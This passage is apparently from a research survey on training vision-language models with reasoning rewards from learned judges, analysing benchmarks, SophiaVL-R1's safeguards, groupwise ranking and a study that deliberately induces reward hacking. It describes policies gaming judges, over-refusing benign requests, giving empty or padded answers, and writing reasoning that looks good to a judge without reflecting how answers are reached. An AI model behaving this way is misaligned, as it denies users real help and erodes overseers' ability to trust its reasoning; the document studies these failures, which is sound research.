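Developers add a thinking reward to reinforce sound reasoning, not just right answers. A second model, the judge, sets this reward by scoring the written reasoning. The reward helps only if the judge's scores satisfy $s>u$. When all the responses in a group have correct answers, the judge has to detect a misread bar or an invalid step without using the answers as evidence.

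### Three kinds of judge

A step-level judge, or process reward model, takes the image, the question and the reasoning so far, and scores the latest step. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VisualPRM400K*, trained a widely used one, VisualPRM, on about 400,000 automatically labelled examples. The labels come from Monte Carlo rollouts, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step. The label depends on how many completions reach the right answer, so it measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is true. Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, point out that later reasoning can bypass a false step. In the bicycle question, a step that gives March's sales as 50 instead of 40 would get a good label, because the answer depends only on January and April.

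A whole-response scorer gives one number to the complete response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the standard construction for text-only models. A linear layer turns the language model's internal representation of the prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a score $r(x,y)$. The training data are pairs of responses in which one, $y^+$, is preferred to the other, $y^-$, and training minimises

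$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing. That suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

Razin and colleagues compared this design with an implicit reward model, which has no scoring layer. It scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. The implicit model relied more on particular words and usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately. A policy might raise its score from such a model just by changing its wording.

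A generative judge writes its verdict as text, and many recent ones write out their reasoning first. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, used reinforcement learning to make a judge reason at length before it assessed images, videos and answers about them. Generating this text takes compute at every training step. *BaseReward* (2025) describes plain scorers as easier to use in reinforcement learning because they are simpler and need less compute, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reduces the compute further by scoring all the responses to a prompt in one pass.

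### How accurate the judges are

*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists three main benchmarks for whole-response judges: VL-RewardBench (1,247 samples), Multimodal RewardBench (4,711 public samples), and MM-RLHF-RewardBench (170 samples). On the first two, the judge picks the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

The generative judges in *Rationale Matters* (2026) achieved some of the highest scores of 2026, with 75.22% on VL-RewardBench and 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports VL-RewardBench scores of 73.06% for its own 7-billion-parameter judge and 72.98% for Skywork-VL-Reward, a judge of the same size. Qwen2-VL-72B, a general model ten times as large, scored only 39.5% with a grading prompt. GPT-4o averaged 62.4% over the benchmark's three categories, according to *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025).

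Only 317 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench test reasoning, so these scores are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. Of the rest, 749 test for hallucination and 181 are general. *Rationale Matters* reports 93.08% for hallucination alone. If that figure and the overall 75.22% belong to the same judge, it got only about 48% of the remaining pairs right, which is worse than guessing. One of the two figures may instead be an average over categories or come from another configuration. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also found leakage, with 326 of the pairs overlapping with a common training set, RLAIF-V. Judges fine-tuned on that set scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it, but their lead disappeared on the other 921 pairs.

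A thinking reward needs a judge that can tell good reasoning from bad when both lead to the right answer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests this by taking easy visual questions that several models answer correctly and inserting one error into the reasoning, such as a misread shape or a circular argument, while keeping the final answer right. The judge has to prefer the original. Video benchmarks have a more basic gap, since the responses in two of the broader ones contain no chain of thought and average only 133 and 104 tokens (*Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, 2026).

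For step-level judges the usual test is VisualProcessBench, which contains 2,866 solutions and 26,950 steps that people marked as correct, incorrect or neutral. Gui and colleagues report these scores:

| Judge | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RelPRM-8B | 66.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 |
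| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct steps and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The general models in the comparison are old by the standards of late 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the best current models could judge. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Gui and colleagues count a step as correct if its score exceeds 0.8, whereas *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the best-performing threshold for each model, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) pools all steps into a micro-F1.

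Even so, 62 is not far above 50, and Gui and colleagues traced much of the weakness to steps about visual relations. For each of 100 questions from the benchmark, they wrote a calculation step and a visual-relation step, each in a correct and an incorrect version. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher in 95 of the calculation pairs but only 64 of the visual ones. In one triangle problem, changing the result of 20 cos 60° from 10 to 11 lowered the score from 0.818 to 0.037, but wrongly describing the side next to the marked angle as the side opposite it raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963. In the bicycle group, a judge like this would catch the faulty subtraction in the last row but might well accept "April 70, January 40".

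*Grounding the Score* (2026) traces the weakness to the design of step-level judges, which score a deduction as if its visual premises were reliable. Its remedy is to list the premises of each step, extract structured evidence from the image separately, and lower the reward where the two disagree. Gui and colleagues instead changed the training data, generating scenes with a program that could check whether "E is left of R" was true and whether it stayed true after an edit moved R. Starting from VisualPRM, they trained on 432,000 solutions for these scenes and 144,000 older ones, and penalised the judge if its score failed to change when an edit made a claim false. The resulting model, RelPRM, correctly ranked 82 of the 100 visual pairs and 97 of the calculation pairs. When the researchers used it to choose the best of eight finished answers, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 42.7%,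 against 41.2% with VisualPRM and 32.8% for the answering model alone. They did not train a policy against RelPRM, which would be a harder test because the policy could adapt to the judge's mistakes.

Judging is harder still when the reasoning includes images made along the way, such as crops or drawings. *What, Whether and How?* (2026) tested models on judging this kind of reasoning. The strongest open model, Ovis2-34B, reached 41.74% accuracy and an F1 of 45.72%, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detection rates for some complex types of error often fell below 5%.

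### SophiaVL-R1

Fan and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to use such a judge in training while limiting the damage from its errors. They collected 470,331 responses that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had produced during a GRPO run, so that the judge would learn from the mistakes that appear during such training. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored the reasoning in each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After removing noisy labels with hand-written rules and balancing the distribution of scores, they kept 156,703 responses, with between 5,000 and 15,000 in each tenth of the scale. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these responses to predict the scores.

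The grading prompt included the image and asked about five things: whether each step follows from the previous one, whether the methods and facts are correct, whether there are flaws or unsupported assumptions, whether the text keeps to one language, and whether it avoids repetition. No criterion asks specifically whether the visual claims match the image, although a careful grader could count a misreading as an incorrect fact. The labels are also only as good as the labeller, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is near the bottom of the table above. (That table measures the grading of single steps, which may be harder than grading a whole response.)

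Two published examples show that the scorer separates good reasoning from bad more clearly in some cases than in others. The correct answer to a question about a parallelogram was 6. One response misread the labels, derived 22.33, found no such option and chose 6 anyway. The scorer gave it 0.2, and gave 0.9 to a response that set opposite sides equal and solved for 6. On a question about stacked triangles, the scorer gave 0.7 to a muddled derivation that Fan and colleagues classify as wrong thinking, close to the 0.9 it gave the response they classify as correct.

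On VL-RewardBench, the 3B scorer reached 48.6% overall, compared with 43.1% for the same model before fine-tuning and 41.5% for GPT-4o-mini. This is still below the 50% expected from random guessing and far below the specialised judges of 2026. On the reasoning pairs it got 54.4%, up from 51.5% before fine-tuning but below GPT-4o-mini's 58.2%. A scorer that answers in tenths may produce many ties, and the result would understate its ability if the evaluation counted ties as errors. Even so, the result is only weak evidence that the scorer can recognise sound reasoning.

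Fan and colleagues knew that the scores would be unreliable and added two safeguards. The first is a trust weight $\gamma$, computed afresh for each group. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean thinking score of the responses with correct answers and $\mu_w$ that of the responses with wrong ones. Then

$$\gamma=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mu_c\ge\mu_w\\ e^{\mu_c-\mu_w} & \text{if } \mu_c<\mu_w\end{cases}$$

If the judge gives higher scores to the reasoning behind wrong answers than to the reasoning behind correct ones, its scores get less weight. In a text-only question about splitting a restaurant bill, one response with an arithmetic error got a thinking score of 0.7, higher than a correct response got. The weight for that group was 0.74, so the wrong responses must have averaged about 0.30 higher than the correct ones.

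The second safeguard, annealing, shrinks the thinking reward as training proceeds. The combined reward for response $i$ at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$R_i=R_i^{o}+\gamma\,\alpha\,e^{-t/T}R_i^{t}$$

where $R_i^{o}$ is the outcome reward and $R_i^{t}$ the thinking score (its superscript is a label, not the step number). With $\alpha$ at 0.3 and $T$ at 1,500, a perfect thinking score adds 0.30 to the reward at the start of training, 0.18 halfway through and 0.11 at the end. GRPO then normalises $R_i$ within the group of eight as usual.

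### The ablation

The researchers trained several versions of the system and compared their accuracy. MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with images, and MMMU has questions from many academic subjects.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 67.5 | 44.0 | 58.7 |
| GRPO with outcome reward only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Thinking reward, neither safeguard | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 |
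| Thinking reward, annealing only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Both safeguards, scorer not fine-tuned | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 |
| Full method | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 |

Without safeguards, the thinking reward erased GRPO's entire gain on MathVista and left the model two points below its starting accuracy on MMMU. Fan and colleagues suggest that the policy over-exploited unreliable scores. Annealing added 2.8 points on MathVista and 3.3 on MMMU, and the trust weight added another 1.1 and 1.3. Fine-tuning the scorer improved accuracy by 2.9 and 4.3 points on the two benchmarks, so the content of the scores also mattered.

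All of these figures measure accuracy, not whether the reasoning became sounder. The model may have reasoned better, or the thinking reward may have helped it find right answers whether or not its reasoning was sound. The comparison with VisualPRM in the same paper also does not settle which kind of judge is better. Fan and colleagues report 48.8% on MathVerse against 30.7% for a model "trained by VisualPRM", but that model was InternVL2.5-8B, a different starting point, and VisualPRM's published gains come from choosing among finished answers.

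The differences are also small. Each version has only one reported run, and the 1.1 points credited to the trust weight on MathVista correspond to about 11 questions in a test set of 1,000. No version uses the trust weight without annealing, and none uses a smaller constant weight. The annealing factor averages 0.63 over the run, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.19 throughout might have worked equally well. The exact schedule seems to matter little, since a linear decline over the same range gave 70.2% on MathVista.

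### Testing the safeguards by derivation

The limits of both safeguards follow from the formulas. What comes next is arithmetic, not experiment.

Thinking scores lie between 0 and 1, so $\mu_c-\mu_w$ cannot fall below −1 and $\gamma$ cannot fall below $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Even a judge that gave every wrong response 1 and every right response 0 would keep more than a third of its influence. The annealing factor also ends at $e^{-1}$, because $t/T$ is 1 at the end of training. So the thinking reward never disappears, and even with the lowest possible trust weight it ends at 14% of its starting strength.

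On questions with an outcome reward of 1 or 0, these limits would be tolerable if the only danger were ranking a wrong answer above a right one, because the thinking reward adds at most 0.3 and cannot do that. Where the outcome reward gives partial credit, the thinking reward can change which answer ranks higher. When two free-form answers earn 0.60 and 0.45 for their overlap with the reference text, the second ranks higher at the start of training if its thinking score is more than 0.5 above the first's.

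The more serious gap is in groups where every answer is right. In these groups, normalisation cancels any common weight on the thinking scores, including $\gamma\alpha e^{-t/T}$, so neither the trust weight nor the annealing has any effect. (The trust weight isn't defined there, because there are no wrong answers to average, but any positive value gives the same result.) The judge's scores alone determine which responses training reinforces, as strongly at step 1,500 as at step 1. Such groups become more common as accuracy rises. If each response to a question has a 90% chance of being right, 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct, and at 95% the figure is 66%. Annealing therefore weakens the judge in mixed groups, where the outcome reward already limits its influence, and leaves it at full strength in all-correct groups, where nothing else limits it.

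The same cancellation occurs when every answer is wrong. Training then reinforces the wrong responses that receive the highest thinking reward from the judge. This could help on hard questions if the judge gives high scores to sound reasoning with a slip at the end, but if it gives them to confident prose, the model learns to write that way.

In mixed groups, $\gamma$ is a single positive number for the whole group, so it cannot change the order in which the judge ranks the correct responses. It also measures only whether the judge's scores agree with the answer key. Suppose that in the bicycle group the judge gives the two sound responses 0.5, the three lucky ones 0.9 and the three wrong ones 0.4. The correct responses average 0.74, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the judge's scores keep their full weight. At the start of training, the advantages are +0.64 for the sound responses and +0.86 for the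 lucky ones, whereas the outcome reward alone would give both +0.77.

The method can also make the opposite mistake and discount an accurate judge's scores. Suppose a good judge gives 0.2 to two responses that guess the right answer and 0.7 to six that reason carefully but make an error in the last subtraction. The trust weight falls to $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, because the wrong answers scored higher. This happens in the kind of group where a thinking reward has the most to add.

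A judge that scores at random keeps nearly all its influence. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half of the eight answers are right, $\mu_c$ exceeds $\mu_w$ in about half of all groups, and the average weight $\gamma$ is about 0.95. The weight can reduce the influence of a judge that is badly wrong about a particular question, but it does little to correct for noise or for a bias common to right and wrong responses.

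A safeguard that acts on single responses or steps could change the judge's order. Fan and colleagues tried one that scored each response three times and reduced the weight of responses whose scores varied. It reached 69.1% on MathVista, lower than with annealing alone. Its range is narrow, because three scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.22, so the weight never falls below 0.80. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* discounts uncertain steps more strongly. Its judge outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the score is reliable, and the adjusted score is

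$$\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A step with a mean of 0.80 and a concentration of 1 drops to 0.66, below a step with a mean of 0.75 and a concentration of 24, which drops only to 0.71. The method was designed for choosing among finished solutions. In GRPO it would still depend on the judge's confidence being low when its scores are unreliable, and it would fail when the judge confidently misreads the same bar as the policy.

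### Three judges in the same training run

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, changed only the judge between runs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, a set of visual reasoning questions, with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.01. One run used only the outcome reward, and each of the others added one thinking reward with a weight of 1 and no annealing.

The step-level judge was Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, which marks each step as right or wrong. The thinking reward was the average over all the steps. The pointwise generative judge was gpt-oss-20b, a text-only model that read one response at a time and gave it a score from 0 to 1. In the last run, the same model received all the correct responses to a question together and ranked them, with ties allowed. If $K$ responses are correct, each one's raw score is

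$$\tilde{s}_i=\frac{b_i+\tfrac12 c_i}{K-1}$$

where $b_i$ is the number of correct responses ranked below it and $c_i$ the number tied with it. Subtracting the average raw score, which is always one half, gives a ranking reward between −0.5 and +0.5. Wrong responses get nothing.

Unlike Fan and colleagues, they also measured a property of the reasoning. Another judge model extracted the conclusion the reasoning supported and compared it with the final answer. Their main metric, reliability-conditioned accuracy, counts an answer only if it is correct and agrees with the reasoning. The figures are percentages, averaged over 500 questions from each of five benchmarks.

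| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| With step-level judge | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| With pointwise generative judge | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

With the outcome reward alone, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from correct answers that the reasoning did not support. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140. Both generative judges prevented this decline. The thinking reward improved consistency, which accuracy does not measure. This is clearest on the 510 open-ended questions, where the outcome reward and the groupwise ranking both reached 44.71% accuracy, but the share of all responses with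 inconsistent reasoning was 14.71% with the outcome reward and 2.75% with the groupwise ranking.

The step-level judge did worst. It kept inconsistency from growing much, but the model ended no more accurate than it had begun. Jia and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the policy came to write responses unlike those the judge had learned from. That is plausible, but *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which introduced this judge, reports that its training data covered only elementary mathematics. Averaging the step scores is another weakness, because padding can raise the average. A response with three right steps and one wrong one scores 0.75, and adding four trivially true steps raises that to 0.875. Fan and colleagues cite this kind of padding as a reason to score reasoning as a whole. The result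 is therefore evidence against only one step-level judge with one way of combining its scores, and a judge such as RelPRM might do better.

The generative judges succeeded on a metric that, like their reward, does not test whether visual claims are true. gpt-oss-20b cannot take images, and the pointwise prompt instructs it not to count a claim as an error if the claim could plausibly come from the image. It can check whether reasoning is coherent and whether it leads to its conclusion, and the metric measures the latter.

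The bicycle group shows what this could do. A judge that could see the chart would rank the two sound responses above the three lucky ones, and the ranking reward would give the sound responses an advantage of +1.39 and the lucky ones +0.23. A text-only judge can reject the made-up rule and the reasoning that leads to 20, but it has no grounds for ranking "April 70, January 40; 70 − 40 = 30" below the true reading. If it ties that response with the two sound ones, all three get +1.15 and the other two lucky responses get zero. The double misreading, which had +0.77 under the outcome reward, now gets a stronger push. (These advantages are again derived from the formulas.)

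### Why ranking did better

Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage of ranking over pointwise scores to side-by-side comparison, which holds all the responses to one standard. Two other differences between the setups might each account for part of the 2.4-point gap. The ranking judge received the reference answer, which the pointwise prompt does not include. And the ranking reward applies only to correct responses, whereas the pointwise score also goes to wrong ones. With a weight of 1, a wrong response with reasoning that looks flawless could earn as much as a right response with a thinking score of 0, so the pointwise reward weakens the incentive to answer correctly.

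They support their explanation with a stability test. For 500 questions with eight responses each, they repeated the judging four times and measured how much the rewards varied. The mean variance was 0.026 for pointwise scores and 0.016 for rankings. But wrong responses always get a ranking reward of zero, so their rewards don't vary. If half of the sampled responses were wrong and the average included them, the mean variance among the correct ones would be 0.032, higher than for pointwise scoring.

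One benefit of ranking is that the judge can place all the correct responses in one tier when it finds no real difference between them, which makes the ranking reward zero for each. If every response in the group is correct and all are tied, the group has no effect on training, whereas normalisation would magnify even a trivial gap between pointwise scores. This protection depends on the judge declaring ties, because a strict order has the same effect whether it is based on trivial differences or serious errors. The group's mean reward equals its share of correct answers, and the lowest-ranked correct response in a strict order earns 0.5, so that response gets a negative advantage whenever more than half of the group is correct. Training then makes a correct response less likely, which is desirable only if the judge had a good reason to rank it last.

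The method of converting ranks into numbers mattered less. Four conversions gave between 53.24% and 54.72% correct and consistent answers, and the variation between training runs may be larger than that spread. In a separate comparison of training data, a run on ViRL ended with 49.88% correct and consistent answers and an overall inconsistency rate of 8.24%. The outcome-only run in the main experiment ended with 47.4% correct and consistent answers and an inconsistency rate of about 19%. If the two runs used the same recipe, as they appear to, chance alone can produce differences about as large as the one between the two generative judges. The 7.3-point gap between ranking and the outcome reward is harder to attribute to chance.

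The same comparison included a run without a judge on GSM8K, a text-only set of arithmetic problems. Accuracy on the five visual benchmarks rose from 49.12% to 51.96%, and inconsistency fell from 5.04% to 3.44%. Training on ViRL gave higher accuracy but lower consistency. A model is less likely to give a correct answer that its reasoning does not support on text problems, which may partly explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in difficulty and answer format.

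### Later work and an objection

Other groups have since trained policies against learned judges. *You Only Judge Once* used its 4-billion-parameter scorer as the reward in GRPO and reports much better open-ended answers, with no loss on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. Cao, Lu and colleagues trained a small reward model to check whether the reasoning and answer agree in meaning, and combined it with a method that splits the advantage between the task and consistency. They report gains in accuracy and consistency across several model families. Neither result establishes that the visual claims in the reasoning became more accurate.

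An objection to the whole approach is that optimising the visible reasoning may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the judge without changing how it reaches its answers. The reasoning then becomes less useful for finding out what the model is doing. OpenAI instead withholds the chain of thought from its automated graders, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

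## Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

Developers of thinking rewards try to make the score as accurate as they can, so their experiments reveal reward errors mostly by accident. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained VLMs on easily computed automatic rewards with known weaknesses and had a much larger model judge the results.

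### Safety questions and three rewards

The experiments used Qwen3-VL-Instruct models in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each main question pairs an image with a request, and the model has to decide whether to help or refuse. The researchers took the questions from public safety benchmarks. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled each question as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote reference responses: a helpful answer for a benign request, a short refusal for a risky one, and an answer with a safety note for an ambiguous one.

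Every model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,439 examples, 88% of them benign, and then with GRPO on 649 questions, 415 benign and 234 risky, with eight responses per question. The clean test set has 320 questions, three quarters of them benign. A second version of the training and test data adds ambiguous questions.

The three rewards use increasing amounts of information. The outcome-only reward knows the risk label and searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The answer-aware reward also counts how many of the reference response's words appear in the response. The evidence-aware reward adds a check of visual content. These are the points for the decision to refuse or answer, after the weighting that each reward applies:

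| Question | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

The name "outcome-only" is misleading because this reward never checks an answer. Any text without a refusal phrase counts as answering. The phrase search is also crude and counts a harmless description of a man "unable to" reach a shelf as a refusal.

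### Why refusing pays

Yao and colleagues set the outcome-only reward values so that refusing would be the safer choice. On the clean training set, a model that cannot tell risky requests from benign ones averages +0.12 per question if it always refuses and −0.12 if it always answers, even though most of the questions are benign. A model that always makes the right decision averages +2.04. On ambiguous questions, refusing earns 1.5 points more than answering, whatever the image shows.

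GRPO changes these incentives because it normalises rewards within each group. The six-point gap on a risky question therefore has no more effect on training than the three-point gap on a benign one. The direction of training depends instead on which questions produce mixed groups, with both refusals and answers. After supervised fine-tuning on mostly benign examples, the model probably answers nearly every benign question, so most of those groups contain no refusals to discourage. Groups on risky questions are more often mixed, and they train the model to refuse. Because all questions share the same weights, some of that effect can carry over to harmless images.

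The outcome-only reward favours empty answers as well as needless refusals. All three rewards deduct 0.01 per word and add 0.1 if the response is longer than five words. When all eight responses to a benign question are answers, they get the same decision score, so the outcome-only reward depends almost entirely on length. If the answers are evenly spaced between 20 and 160 words, the shortest gets an advantage of +1.53 and the longest −1.53, whatever they contain. The six-word reply "The picture shows an ordinary scene" receives a reward of 1.54, while a careful 100-word answer receives 0.60.

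The answer-aware reward counters both tendencies. It is

$$r=\tfrac12 b+3\sqrt{c}+\ell$$

where $b$ is the unweighted decision score, $c$ is the share of the reference's distinct words that occur in the response, and $\ell$ stands for the small adjustments for length and repetition. Covering a quarter of the reference's words is worth 1.5 points, so there is now a reason to write something relevant. But the word count ignores order. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" earn the same.

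The evidence-aware reward adds $0.75\sqrt{e}-1.6h$, where $e$ is the share of items on a prepared list of the image's contents that the response mentions, and $h$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. The lists average about 19 entries. A response can raise $e$ by naming listed objects without making any true claim about them. If the list has "mug" but not "cup", a response that correctly mentions a cup loses points unless the reference contains "cup".

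### Four measures of failure

The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response. In one task, it classified whether a trained model's response was hacking, which its prompt defined to include needless refusals, generic answers and safe-looking text that neglects the task. In the other, it scored two responses to the same question from 0 to 10, one from before reinforcement learning ($y_{\text{SFT}}$) and one from after ($y_{\text{RL}}$).

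The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of trained responses that the judge labels as hacking:

$$\text{RHR}=\Pr[\,y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\,]$$

The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among only those questions on which training raised the reward:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr[\,y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\,]$$

The other two measures use the marks $m_i$ for question $i$. The reward-oracle gap (ROG) is the average change in marks, and the worse rate (WR) is the share of questions on which the marks fell:

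$$\text{ROG}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m_i^{\text{RL}}-m_i^{\text{SFT}}\big),\qquad \text{WR}=\Pr[\,m^{\text{RL}}<m^{\text{SFT}}\,]$$

Despite its name, the reward-oracle gap contains no reward. A negative value simply means that the judge liked the responses less after training.

The hacking rate (RHR) cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused a failure, because the model may have refused harmless requests before training began. The NRFR is meant to address this by measuring the failure rate only on questions where the reward rose. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 100 responses, an RHR of 30%, and the reward rose on 40 of the questions. If the failures were unrelated to the reward, about 12 of the 40 would be flagged, and the NRFR would also be about 30%. If 24 of the 40 are flagged, the NRFR is 60%, and the reward gains are concentrated on failures. Yao and colleagues found that the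 NRFR was higher than the RHR for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, and they conclude that training created new failures.

The NRFR doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it doesn't check whether the earlier response had the same fault. If the model needlessly refuses both before and after training but uses two fewer words afterwards, the reward rises by 0.02 and the NRFR counts an old failure as newly rewarded. A cleaner measure would be the share of responses that the judge flags after training but not before. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a text-only study, describes an open dispute over whether hacking is inherited from the base model or amplified by training. It recommends checking whether the model already produces the accepted wrong answers across prompts. The reward-oracle gap and the worse rate are better evidence that training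 did harm, since both directly compare responses from before and after training.

### Results by reward and model size

The figures below are for the clean data. The first three columns of percentages are hacking rates.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With keyword evidence | Answer-aware: change in marks | Answer-aware: worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
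| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the reward rose while the average mark fell at every model size, by 0.98 for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model. This meets Wang and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy improves at the expense of the true objective. Under the answer-aware reward, the average mark rose at every size, so training did not meet that definition on average. The judge still flagged between 12% and 26% of responses, though some of those failures may have existed before training.

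At 32B, 54.9% of responses scored lower after reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward than before it, but the judge flagged only 18.3% as hacking. At least 36.6% of all responses therefore scored lower without being flagged. The deduction for length could explain this, because a shorter answer can lose marks for helpfulness and detail without being a refusal or a template.

Larger models did better under the outcome-only reward, but nearly all of the improvement had appeared by 8B. A further fourfold increase in size lowered the hacking rate by only 0.8 points, or about three questions in the test set. The 2B model differed from the larger ones in more than size, because its supervised fine-tuning used 4-bit weights.

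The 17-point gain from the answer-aware reward at both 2B and 4B is large and unlikely to be noise, but it may overstate the improvement. The reward is higher when a response uses the reference's words, and the judge also sees a reference when scoring. If the same model wrote the training and test references, a policy that has learned to write like that model has an advantage with the judge, whether or not it understands the image better.

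With ambiguous questions in the data, the outcome-only hacking rate rose to 48.1% at 2B and 39.3% at 4B. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward's blind spots on borderline cases rather than the difficulty of the questions. The incentives support this explanation, since the outcome-only values favour refusal on 56% of the questions in the ambiguous training set, compared with 36% in the clean one. But the test set also changed, and 182 of its 512 questions are ambiguous. If the 2B model still failed on 42.6% of the clear-cut questions, a failure rate of about 58% on the ambiguous ones would account for the whole rise, even if training on borderline cases did no harm.

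*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a text-only parallel to over-refusal, in which legal reasoning models trained with GRPO on surface features abstained strategically. Training can easily spread refusal or abstention because the same words fit almost any question. *Wrong the Same Way* found that hacking increased as wrong answers became more universal across prompts, and that the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

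### Does checking the image help?

Adding keyword evidence to the answer-aware reward raised the hacking rate at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Yao and colleagues then tried a model judge on chart questions. It labelled each response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded, which added 1, 0.25 or −1 to the reward. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual checks help only if the verifier is reliable.

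This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the task changed along with the verifier. Chart questions usually have definite answers, while requests about risky images require judging whether to refuse. The hacking rate without any evidence check was also much lower on charts (10.0%) than on safety questions (25.5% for the 2B model). A proper test would use both verifiers on both tasks.

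The chart result is also weakened by the use of Qwen3-VL-235B to judge responses both during training and afterwards. It used different prompts for training and evaluation, but a policy that learned to exploit the judge's misreadings would score well with both. For example, if the judge tends to accept a bar's height when the response states it confidently, training would reinforce confident misreadings and the evaluation would count them as grounded. The safety experiments do not have this problem, because they used the large judge only for evaluation.

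The keyword result is harder to dismiss because the direction was the same at all four model sizes. However, the differences are small, equivalent to 7 to 11 questions out of 320, and the four models answered the same questions, so they are not independent tests. The cause is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to list visible objects. But the keyword version added both an evidence bonus for listed objects and a penalty for unlisted words, and the penalty can be larger. A response in which half of the content words are unlisted loses 0.8, while the largest possible bonus is 0.75. The harm may therefore come from the penalty.

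Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, and varied the judge that supplied the reward. In one run the judge was UnifiedReward-2.0, a reward model trained on many short captions. The descriptions became shorter and shorter until the model wrote only ":description". In another run the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, without further training. It gave higher scores to long text, and the policy learned to write long passages with little basis in the image.

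A third reward was the share of multiple-choice questions about the image that a text-only model answered correctly from the description, so no model had to judge the description itself. The researchers kept only questions that a VLM could answer with the image but not without it. To test the finished descriptions, they had another text-only model use them to answer questions from 11 benchmarks.

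| Reward | Average score | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 38.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 71.4 |
| Answers to questions | 48.3 | 80.5 |

Both judges were exploitable, but only one made the captions less useful on average. The verbose captions scored higher than those of the untrained model, presumably because they contained more of the facts that a question might ask about. The third reward also has an advantage because the test resembles it. On a separate caption benchmark, training with that reward raised the coverage of image details from 59.3 to 73.7, but factuality, or how often the model's claims were true, rose only from 79.3 to 80.5.

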